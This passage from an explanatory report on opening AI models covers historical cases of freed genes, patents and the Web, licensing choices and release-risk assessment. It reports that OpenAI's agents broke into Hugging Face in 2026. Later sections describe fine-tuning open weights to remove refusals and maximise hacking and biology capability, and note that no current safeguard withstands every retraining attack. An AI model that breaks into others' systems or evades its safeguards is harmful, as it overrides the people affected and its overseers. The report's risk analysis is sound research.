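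The comparison groups also differ. Sampat and Williams compared only genes that somebody had tried to patent, so any research deterred by the mere threat of a patent would be missing from both groups. Some patents may also have had an effect even if the average effect was zero. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two breast-cancer genes to stop other laboratories from selling tests, until the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural DNA cannot be patented.

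The contrast suggests that secrecy harms later AI research more than formal ownership does. A published model with a restrictive licence resembles a patented gene, because researchers can at least examine it. A model available only through an API is more like Celera's database, and testers have to interpret the API's terms of service for themselves.

### Bell Labs

In the mid-twentieth century, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) ran nearly all of the US telephone network. It also owned Western Electric, which made the equipment. Most of the research came from Bell Laboratories, where scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. The group, known as the Bell System, held 7,820 patents by 1956, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States.

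The US government pressed for access to AT&T's patents, although it had first wanted to break up the company. In 1949 it sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, arguing that the two were shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the break-up. In 1954 AT&T offered concessions it could accept, and the only major one was to license its patents for reasonable royalties. By early that year its shares had gained about 11% more than the wider market's performance would suggest, probably because investors saw that a break-up was becoming less likely.

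In January 1956, AT&T signed a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. AT&T had to license every existing patent free of charge, except to three large companies that already had their own agreements with it. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. The decree also barred AT&T from every business other than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect of freeing Bell's patents by counting how often other companies' new patents cited them. They matched each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations of the two groups followed the same trend until a settlement was expected, when other companies began citing Bell's patents more often than the matched ones. The gap closed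 around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired and so would have been free even without the settlement.

In a 2017 draft of the study, the same economists put the increase at 17% over the first five years. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of it. Their inventions building on Bell's patents rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, established companies, which had already been better able to negotiate licences. Bell built less on its own patents, but this decline was smaller than the increase among others. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives the published estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion.

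In telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, follow-on invention did not rise. Competitors could copy Bell's telephone designs for free, but they had hardly anyone to sell to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In other industries, Bell had supplied ideas but not products, and the decree barred it from starting to sell products there. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free licences are a poor remedy when the patent owner also controls the customers.

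Patent citations are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them and many useful inventions are never patented. Bell is also an unusual case, because regulators set its prices to guarantee a return on its investments. It could keep funding research after losing its royalties, which is harder for an AI developer that relies on sales to recover its training costs.

In 1952, before the decree, Bell began licensing its transistor patents to any company for a $25,000 advance on royalties, partly to look cooperative during the lawsuit. It also held a nine-day course at which its engineers explained how to make transistors. More than 30 companies took licences. A young Japanese company, which later became Sony, took one in 1953 and was selling pocket radios by 1957.

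*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that inventions building on the transistor patents jumped after 1952. The increase was steepest among companies that had attended the training, although others contributed more inventions in total. When Bell cut its royalty from 5% to 2% of the selling price in 1953, inventions did not rise further. This suggests that getting a licence and being shown how the technology worked mattered more than a few percentage points of royalty. It is weak evidence that price never matters, because the cut came only a year after the licences and companies still had to pay 2%.

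### The World Wide Web

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, held the rights to the first Web software because Tim Berners-Lee had written it while working there. By 1993 the Web had a small following outside physics and several competitors. The best known was Gopher, which the University of Minnesota had developed to let people find documents through menus. Early that year the university announced that it would charge some users of its Gopher software, and people building on the Web began to fear that CERN would do the same.

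They told Berners-Lee so. Scientific American's *The world wide web became free 20 years ago today* (2013) reports that he later recalled being "accosted in the corridors" at technical meetings. He and CERN decided to release the code, expecting that a large group of volunteers would always stay ahead of any company that tried to control the Web or charge for it. Robert Cailliau, who worked with him on the project, writes that they were more interested in making something useful than in getting rich, and that CERN normally gave its technology away. Cailliau then spent about six months working with CERN's lawyers to turn the decision into a sound legal document.

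CERN released its Web software through a short statement dated 30 April 1993 and addressed "to whom it may concern". According to Smith and Flückiger's *Licensing the Web*, CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in three pieces of software: a simple browser, a server and a library of shared code. This put them in the public domain in the legal sense. For the next version, in 1994, CERN kept the copyright and used an open-source licence, according to its own history. A copyright owner can attach conditions to a licence, but once CERN had given up its rights in the 1993 code, it could no longer object to anything people did with it.

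The measurements of the Web's growth are crude. The Web made up 1% of internet traffic in 1993, and there were an estimated 630 million websites twenty years later, according to CERN figures repeated in IBTimes' *World Wide Web Public Anniversary* (2013). Nobody can compare this with how the Web would have grown if CERN had charged for it. Gopher faded after its university asked for money, which suggests that charging can hurt adoption, but the Web also had better links and soon had pictures. Walter Hoogland calls the release "the best thing we could have done", but he is not a neutral judge because he was one of the two people who signed the statement.

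CERN gave up whatever income it might have earned from licences. Nobody knows how much that would have been, and a fee might have killed the Web before it earned anything. CERN also lost its central role in the project when Berners-Lee moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 and set up the Web's standards body there. In return, CERN got a permanent place in the history of computing and a tool that its own physicists used every day. It could afford to forgo the income because member governments funded it and the software had cost a tiny fraction of what a particle accelerator does.

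Free code did not prevent private companies from becoming very powerful on the Web. Google and Facebook built closed services on top of open standards, and much of their strength came from data, advertising customers and computers, which CERN could not have made public when it released the Web's code.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the only AI system among the four cases. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won an international prediction contest with AlphaFold 2, which computes a protein's shape from the order of the molecules in its chain.

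Biologists wanted the details of AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind was slow to provide them. A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington built a competitor, RoseTTAFold, and described it in June 2021. The next month DeepMind published its method in the journal *Nature* along with the code. It first limited the weights to non-commercial use and removed that limit in January 2022. It is hard to tell how much the competition hurried DeepMind, which also stood to gain scientific prestige from a release.

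DeepMind also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded data centre, to open a free database of predicted protein shapes. By July 2022 it covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had catalogued. Anyone can look up a shape there without running the model. Google DeepMind counts more than two million users, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The company cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new structures determined in the laboratory. Those scientists chose to use it, so this comparison is weaker than the one between genes freed in 2002 and 2003.

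DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 less openly. It developed the new version with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential medicines, which makes it much more valuable to a drug company. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a written outline of the algorithm but no code or weights. Scientists could use a website that allowed a handful of predictions a day, restricted which molecules they could test, and barred commercial use. DeepMind said it was balancing scientific access against Isomorphic's commercial interests.

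More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. They pointed out that the journal normally expects authors to share their code, and that readers could not check the results without it. Days after the publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024, but only for non-commercial use. The protest therefore won access for university researchers, who had to apply for the weights, but not for drug start-ups.

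Other developers were already rebuilding AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 under a licence that permits commercial use, and reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published a version called Protenix, and an academic and industrial consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. They could do this quickly because the *Nature* paper explained the method and because the main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have contributed to since 1971.

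That route may not work for later systems. In February 2026 Isomorphic published a report on its own drug-design system, IsoDDE, which it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on an especially hard test. The report does not explain how the system works, and Isomorphic has released neither code nor weights, so outside scientists can't check the results by running the model. Isomorphic uses the system for its own drug programmes and for partners such as Novartis and Eli Lilly.

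### What carries over to AI

Running costs are the most obvious difference. A gene sequence costs almost nothing to read, and a company with a free patent licence pays only for its own factory, whereas every request to an AI model uses compute. The AlphaFold database avoided this problem because the questions were known in advance, so DeepMind could pay to run the model once for each protein and the institute only has to store the answers. Nobody can store answers to everything people might ask a general-purpose chatbot, so publishing such a model helps people without hardware less than the Bermuda Principles helped a small genetics laboratory.

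If a few cloud companies own the chips and also sell their own AI services, open weights could have as little effect as Bell's free telephone patents did. A start-up would have the technology but still need its largest competitor's permission to reach customers. Unlike Bell, which gained nothing by connecting other people's telephones, cloud companies currently earn money by hosting other people's models.

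We can learn little about misuse from the historical studies. Williams counted papers and tests, and Watzinger and his co-authors counted patent citations. A dangerous invention would raise these counts just as a useful one does. Supporters of open AI can therefore cite the studies as evidence that access speeds up later work, but not that the extra work is worth the risk. With the genome and the Web, hardly anyone expected that a single malicious user could do great harm with the released material itself, but some biologists do worry about this with systems that design proteins.

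AI models go out of date quickly, so if a year of restriction means a year of follow-on research is lost, as seems to have happened with Celera's genes, closing a model for a year may waste most of its useful life. But fast development also brings substitutes sooner. Researchers who were shut out of AlphaFold 3 had a usable alternative within months, while Bell's competitors could have waited up to 17 years for a patent to expire. Substitutes arrive only if somebody can build them, which in AlphaFold's case took published methods and public data. Developers of the strongest general models now publish much less about their methods and data.

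The lack of a strong public funder may matter most. The Bermuda Principles held because two funders paid for nearly all the work and could punish laboratories that broke the rule. Public funding also limited how long Celera's monopoly could last, since its customers knew that a free version was coming. No public body pays a comparable share of the cost of training leading AI models, so none can demand daily release as a condition of its grants or promise a free equivalent in two years. *Nature* had some influence over AlphaFold 3 because DeepMind wanted to publish there. A developer that announces its models on its own website doesn't need an editor's approval. A government that wanted those models opened would have to rely on something closer to the Bell decree.

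## Choosing what to release and on what terms

When no funder or court can force a developer to publish an AI model, the developer decides which parts to release, under what licence and when. Companies tend to call the result "open" regardless of these choices, so several organisations have written tests for judging that claim.

### Which parts to publish

In the smallest useful release, the developer runs the model privately and publishes the results. It can add a paper on how it built the model, or an evaluation set, a collection of test questions that outsiders can put to other models. A larger release includes the weights, and the fullest adds the training code and data.

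People who have a model's weights can keep working when a hosted service refuses to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from October 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they asked for help analysing the attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

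In October 2026, OpenAI released a model's mathematical findings but not the model itself. It had announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it began training in late August had resolved more than 100 open problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. It also reports that OpenAI provided 10 summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not release the model, its name or the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written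 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Mathematicians still benefited a lot, because anyone can reuse a theorem for free once it has been proved. As with the AlphaFold database, the developer pays to run the model once and everyone else can use the stored answers. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts reports that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human who had found one of the proofs would have immediately won a Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize.

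Readers can check a proof without the model, but it takes time. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, which a computer can check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A Lean version can also mislead if it doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The argument in the paper differed from the one the computer had checked, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

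Claims about the model itself are harder to check. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advises people to treat this as unverified until outsiders can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published work on 372 of them, roughly 9%, but it published only the results it considered significant, so this isn't the model's success rate. Sutherland also wants to see the problems the model failed to solve. They would make a demanding evaluation set, and because nobody has the answers, there is little risk that a model saw them in training.

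OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine academics who advise AI companies without pay. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks developers to publish the model's name, prompts, time taken and estimated cost for each result, and to use a repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI instead used its own page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and gave an average figure for computing rather than one for each result.

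AGMAI's larger objection is to developers testing advanced mathematical problems on private models at all. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* describes this worry as a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI replies that the tests help it develop tools for scientists and that it is working to release the model, though it gives no date. If it had stopped testing, mathematicians would have remained on equal terms but would not have these proofs.

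OpenAI's next big announcement was less open. On 26 October it claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists. The committee kept the proof private for about a month while checking it, then released it after complaints. A critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, argues that the delay let OpenAI's claims stand while nobody outside could challenge them. The committee thought it responsible to check the proof before distributing it, but this defence would be stronger if OpenAI had also waited to announce the result.

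### Which licence to attach

The mathematics manuscripts carry an open-source licence, according to International Business Times, but much of the material may be in the public domain in the legal sense regardless of OpenAI's licence. Copyright can cover the wording of a proof but not the mathematics in it, and US law protects the wording only if it has a human author.

Licences for weights, code and data have larger commercial consequences. This table compares what the four main kinds allow three users to do.

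| Terms | University | Start-up | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-domain dedication, such as CC0 | Anything | Anything, including selling it | Anything, including selling a closed version |
| Permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 | Anything, if it keeps the legal notices | The same, including selling it | The same, including selling a closed version |
| Company licence, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1 | Research and teaching, apart from banned uses | Commercial use, with "Built with Llama" on display | Needs Meta's permission if it had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out |
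| Non-commercial licence, such as DeepMind's for AlphaFold 3 | Research, after applying for the weights | No commercial use | No commercial use, and no training a similar model on the outputs |

The differences between the first two rows are small but can matter to a company's lawyers. With CC0, the owner waives copyright but keeps any patents. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Apache 2.0 includes permission to use the contributors' patents, but withdraws it from anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. A start-up that expects to become a target for patent suits may prefer Apache 2.0.

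Company licences vary more. Meta counts users on the day it releases the model, so a start-up that passes 700 million later can keep using Llama 3.1. For Llama 4, Meta refused a licence to people and companies based in the European Union, although they could use products that others had built with it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence but added a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

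Chinese developers have generally used more permissive licences than American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, compared with 29% of American models, according to the Manhattan Institute. These percentages count every release equally, however widely it is used, and leave out closed models. The Chinese figure may fall if more developers there require large commercial users to negotiate separately, as some already do.

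Whether copyright covers model weights is still unsettled. Henderson and Lemley's doubts gained some support in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when a US federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author, though that case concerned a picture rather than a model.

Whether copyright covers a model's weights affects whom its licence binds. If it does, anyone who copies the weights without permission infringes copyright, even if they got the file from someone else. Otherwise the licence is only a contract, which binds the people who agreed to it. Suppose a start-up accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama and passes the file to a rival that hasn't accepted them. Meta could sue the start-up for breaking the contract, but would struggle to stop the rival. The uncertainty mainly weakens restrictive licences, because someone using a model under the permissive MIT licence loses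 nothing if it turns out that they never needed permission.

The rights of people whose work went into the training data are unsettled too. In November 2025, two European courts came to different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court sided with GEMA, the German music-rights society, and held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The cases involved different models and laws, so both courts could be right. But if a published model contains someone's lyrics, an MIT licence from its developer doesn't give users permission to copy them.

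### When to publish

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI usually publish weights at or near launch, when the model is most useful to other people. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1 about four months after announcing the model, under Apache 2.0. It took about a year to publish those of Grok-2, under a licence that restricts using the model to train others. A start-up can't plan a product around releases if the company decides their timing and terms case by case.

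Software companies can make such promises binding. Under the Business Source License, a company publishes its code with commercial limits that expire on a fixed date, at most four years later, when an open-source licence replaces them. Users already have the code, so the company doesn't have to do anything on that date. A developer could publish weights in the same way, but anyone who ignored the limits would have the whole model from the start. If the developer kept the weights secret until the date, users would have to trust it to publish them.

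The leading American developers are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any developer using the safe harbour should have to release capable open-weight versions of its models at predictable intervals, once each version has passed independent risk tests. The institute admits that such a model has to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. It believes that a narrow range of models meets all three conditions.

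If an older American model is only about as good as the best Chinese open models, distillers can already learn most of what it would offer from the Chinese ones. Companies still cite distillation as one reason for not publishing even their older models, and they would join the safe harbour partly to prevent it. The objection is much stronger against releasing the latest model.

Lost income is a more serious difficulty. The developer in the earlier cost example needs to sell 125 trillion tokens at its full price to recover its training bill. That means selling about 10 trillion a month if the schedule allows twelve months, or about 21 trillion if it allows six. But a long delay makes the release less useful. The Manhattan Institute cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the closed leaders on cyber tasks. If the gap is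 similar in other kinds of work, an American model published after a year would be worse than free alternatives. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by publishing a smaller model early and keeping its strongest one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Companies may also decide that the safe harbour isn't worth releasing model weights for. They already share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A developer that stayed out would keep all its models closed and still benefit if its competitors caught a distiller. One that joined could never recall its weights, even if Congress later repealed the legal protection. A company whose models failed the safety tests might get the protection without publishing anything, unless the law required it to offer a weaker model instead.

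Given these objections, the trade seems most attractive to companies that would publish anyway, such as Meta or Nvidia. To persuade a developer that sells only closed models, the government would probably have to offer something the developer wants more, such as public contracts.

### How to judge a claim of openness

The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that approves open-source software licences, published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer doesn't have to release the training data, but must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

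The OSI left the data out because developers often can't legally share it. A hospital, for example, may be able to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them. Critics, including Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, reply that people can't properly study or rebuild a model without knowing exactly what went into it. Meta also objected, but on the grounds that no single definition suits AI. A practical problem is that somebody would have to pay for the training run to prove that the information is enough to build an equivalent system.

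The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues published in 2024, lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes by degree of openness. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the weights and architecture along with basic documentation and test results. Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The highest class, Open Science, adds the training data, a research paper and copies of the weights saved during training. Every required component needs a suitable open licence, so a model whose weights are published under restrictive terms doesn't qualify for any class.

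*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), recommends this framework for deciding whether an AI system is open enough to count as a digital public good. The Digital Public Goods Alliance gives that label to open software, data and content that help with the UN's development goals, but it had not yet recognised any AI system. The study argues that openness is a matter of degree and, like Solaiman and colleagues, distinguishes an open licence from real access. Officials at the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, add that demanding full openness could create risks of misuse. The study's survey had only 37 participants, so it is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

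Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, which is different from what they let people use. It scores them on 100 indicators, such as where the training data came from, how much compute they used and what people do with the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition also changed some indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored below average even though they publish model weights.

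The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models fewer legal duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. These developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data.

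The EU AI Act's relief for open-source models doesn't cover those that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or limits the number of users. The Act doesn't require developers to release their training code, so a model can count as open-source in the EU without meeting the OSI's definition. These rules give smaller developers a reason to choose a permissive licence, but little reason to publish more than the weights and some documentation.

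### Three models, part by part

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes nearly everything it makes. The table compares OLMo 3, from November 2025, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 are older, but their papers make clear what Meta and OpenAI withheld. Each part of a model scores 1 if it is public without significant restrictions, 0.5 if it is incomplete or has restrictive terms, and 0 if the developer withheld it.

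| Part | OLMo 3 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Description of the data | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Architecture and training method | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights saved during training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Llama's weights lose half a point because of Meta's licence, and its data description loses another half point because Meta gave only the broad mixture of sources. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives test results but explicitly withholds the architecture, training method and make-up of the data.

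The OSI named an earlier OLMo as one of the few models that met its definition. Llama 3.1 fails the definition on its licence, training code and data information. Its licence also keeps it out of even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework and disqualifies it from the EU's relief. The largest version would be excluded from that relief anyway, because Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train it.

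The separate scores are more useful than the totals because which parts matter depends on the user. If Meta switched Llama 3.1 to Apache 2.0, its total would rise only to 3.5, but Meta's largest rivals could use the model without asking permission. A bank that wants to keep its customers' data on its own servers may need only the weights. A researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a test question or had memorised the answer needs the training data, and only OLMo's is public.

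Releasing training data carries legal risk, even for OLMo, which gets full marks for data. The Allen Institute can license its web pages and documents as a collection, but other people wrote most of them. Anyone can search the collection for their own writing and complain or sue, which gives a commercial developer with more money to lose a strong reason to keep its data private.

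## Judging whether a model is safe to publish

Publishing training data mainly creates legal risk for the developer, but publishing the weights of a very capable model can also put other people at risk, including people who have never used it. To judge whether that risk is acceptable, the developer has to name a specific harm, ask what people can already do without the model, and estimate what the release would add. It also has to consider the benefits to defenders and researchers, and that it can never recall the weights. Governments and outside experts who disagree with the decision have to answer the same questions.

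### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines and closed models. Their framework has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and lists the existing defences, then gathers evidence of the added risk, works out how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

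A test showing that an open model can write a convincing scam email proves very little about whether releasing the model would do harm, because criminals wrote such emails long before language models existed. The release does harm only through scams that criminals wouldn't otherwise have sent, or that wouldn't otherwise have worked. Many scams written with the model will still fail, because email services also check who sent a message and where its links lead.

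Kapoor and his co-authors compared published studies of misuse with the framework and found that most had skipped at least one step, often the comparison with existing tools. They tentatively judged that open models added little risk of cyberattacks, but found that open image models were already adding to the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Their judgement about cyberattacks is now out of date. By 2026 the strongest models could write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help. The framework can still be used, because applying the same six steps to the new evidence gives a different answer.

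A bigger problem is that the baseline for comparison rises with each release. Suppose five developers each publish a model that adds 10% to what attackers could do with the previous one. Each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but together they have added 61%. The White House adviser David Sacks used the same reasoning in July 2026, when he wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If every country accepts this, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone. Assessors can partly correct for the rising baseline by also comparing each model with what attackers could do at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

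### Testing a model at its worst

An open model's behavior at launch is a poor guide to its risk, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to biological threats.

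In both areas, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its own rules require extra safeguards. It was slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models but did not greatly extend what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is better evidence than a count of how often the original model refuses, since it accounts for what attackers will do. But OpenAI was still testing its own product against its own threshold. Attackers have years to improve on what OpenAI's researchers managed in a limited time, and they can connect the model to software that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. The comparison with other open models also has the moving-baseline problem. OpenAI could publish a slightly more capable biology model partly because its competitors had already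 published theirs.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Exam-style tests can measure what a model knows about biology, but making a virus also requires keeping cells alive and handling tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them. An early study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND Corporation, 2024), tested only how much a model would help with planning. Teams planned an attack with or without a language model, and experts who scored the plans found no significant difference in how workable they were.

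*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large randomised trial to put novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly chose about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet. The others had only the internet, which provided the comparison needed to assess marginal risk.

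| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only about nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, so the difference means very little. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, a trial of this size could not have ruled out chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into virologists, but it is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large improvement on individual steps.

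The participants used closed models, but open models usually catch up within months, so the result is probably a fair guide to what open models could do for novices in early 2026. No one has published a comparable trial of the models released since then. This trial also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

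A developer can also try to reduce the risk that a release adds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve much, since people with the weights can undo it. But if the model never learned the dangerous material, they have to teach it that material from the beginning.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering out documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtered models did badly on questions about the missing material, but the researchers measured no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected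 by methods applied after training.

The protection has a large gap, because the filtered model can still use the missing information if somebody puts it into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine that finds it. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for. It also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need some of the same material. The model is also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger one might work out some of the removed information from the harmless biology left in its training data.

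Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding it to attack. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, built its GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The company attributes the new model's hacking ability to further training in longer and more varied task environments. Filtering the base model's training data wouldn't have removed an ability gained later, and a developer that skipped the further training would probably have a worse programming model to sell.

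Researchers are also trying to build models whose safeguards survive retraining. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands every retraining attack. For now, a developer should assume that a determined user will be able to use any capability the model has.

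### Weights that nobody can recall

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can add a filter, ban the users responsible or switch the model off. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking ability, according to SC Media. Governments can't do that with a model that people have already downloaded.

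Because publication is permanent, it can be worth delaying even when the model is probably safe. Suppose a developer is considering three more months of testing. Publishing would bring the public $10 million of benefits a month. There is a 2% chance that the model would help attackers do $5 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that the testing would reveal the danger if it exists. The delay is worthwhile if

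p × d × m × H > b × t

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that testing reveals it, H is the damage, b is the monthly benefit and t is the delay in months. The marginal risk is represented by m, the share of the damage that wouldn't happen without this release. If m is 1, the delay prevents $50 million of expected damage and costs $30 million in lost benefits, so the developer should wait. If an equally capable model is already public and half the damage would happen anyway, m is 0.5. The delay then prevents only $25 million of expected damage, so the developer should publish.

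Developers have to test an open-weight model before releasing it, because they can't withdraw it afterward. If they could, they would have less reason to wait, since they could release the model, watch how people used it, and withdraw it at the first sign of serious harm.

The numbers are invented, and real developers don't know most of the real values. Lowering p from 2% to 1% reverses the first answer, and no current test can distinguish between those two probabilities. The calculation is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for settling whether to publish.

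How long the danger lasts also depends on the type of harm. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't become outdated in the same way.

Permanence is also one of the main attractions of open weights. AISI notes that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue.

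### How many months a delay buys

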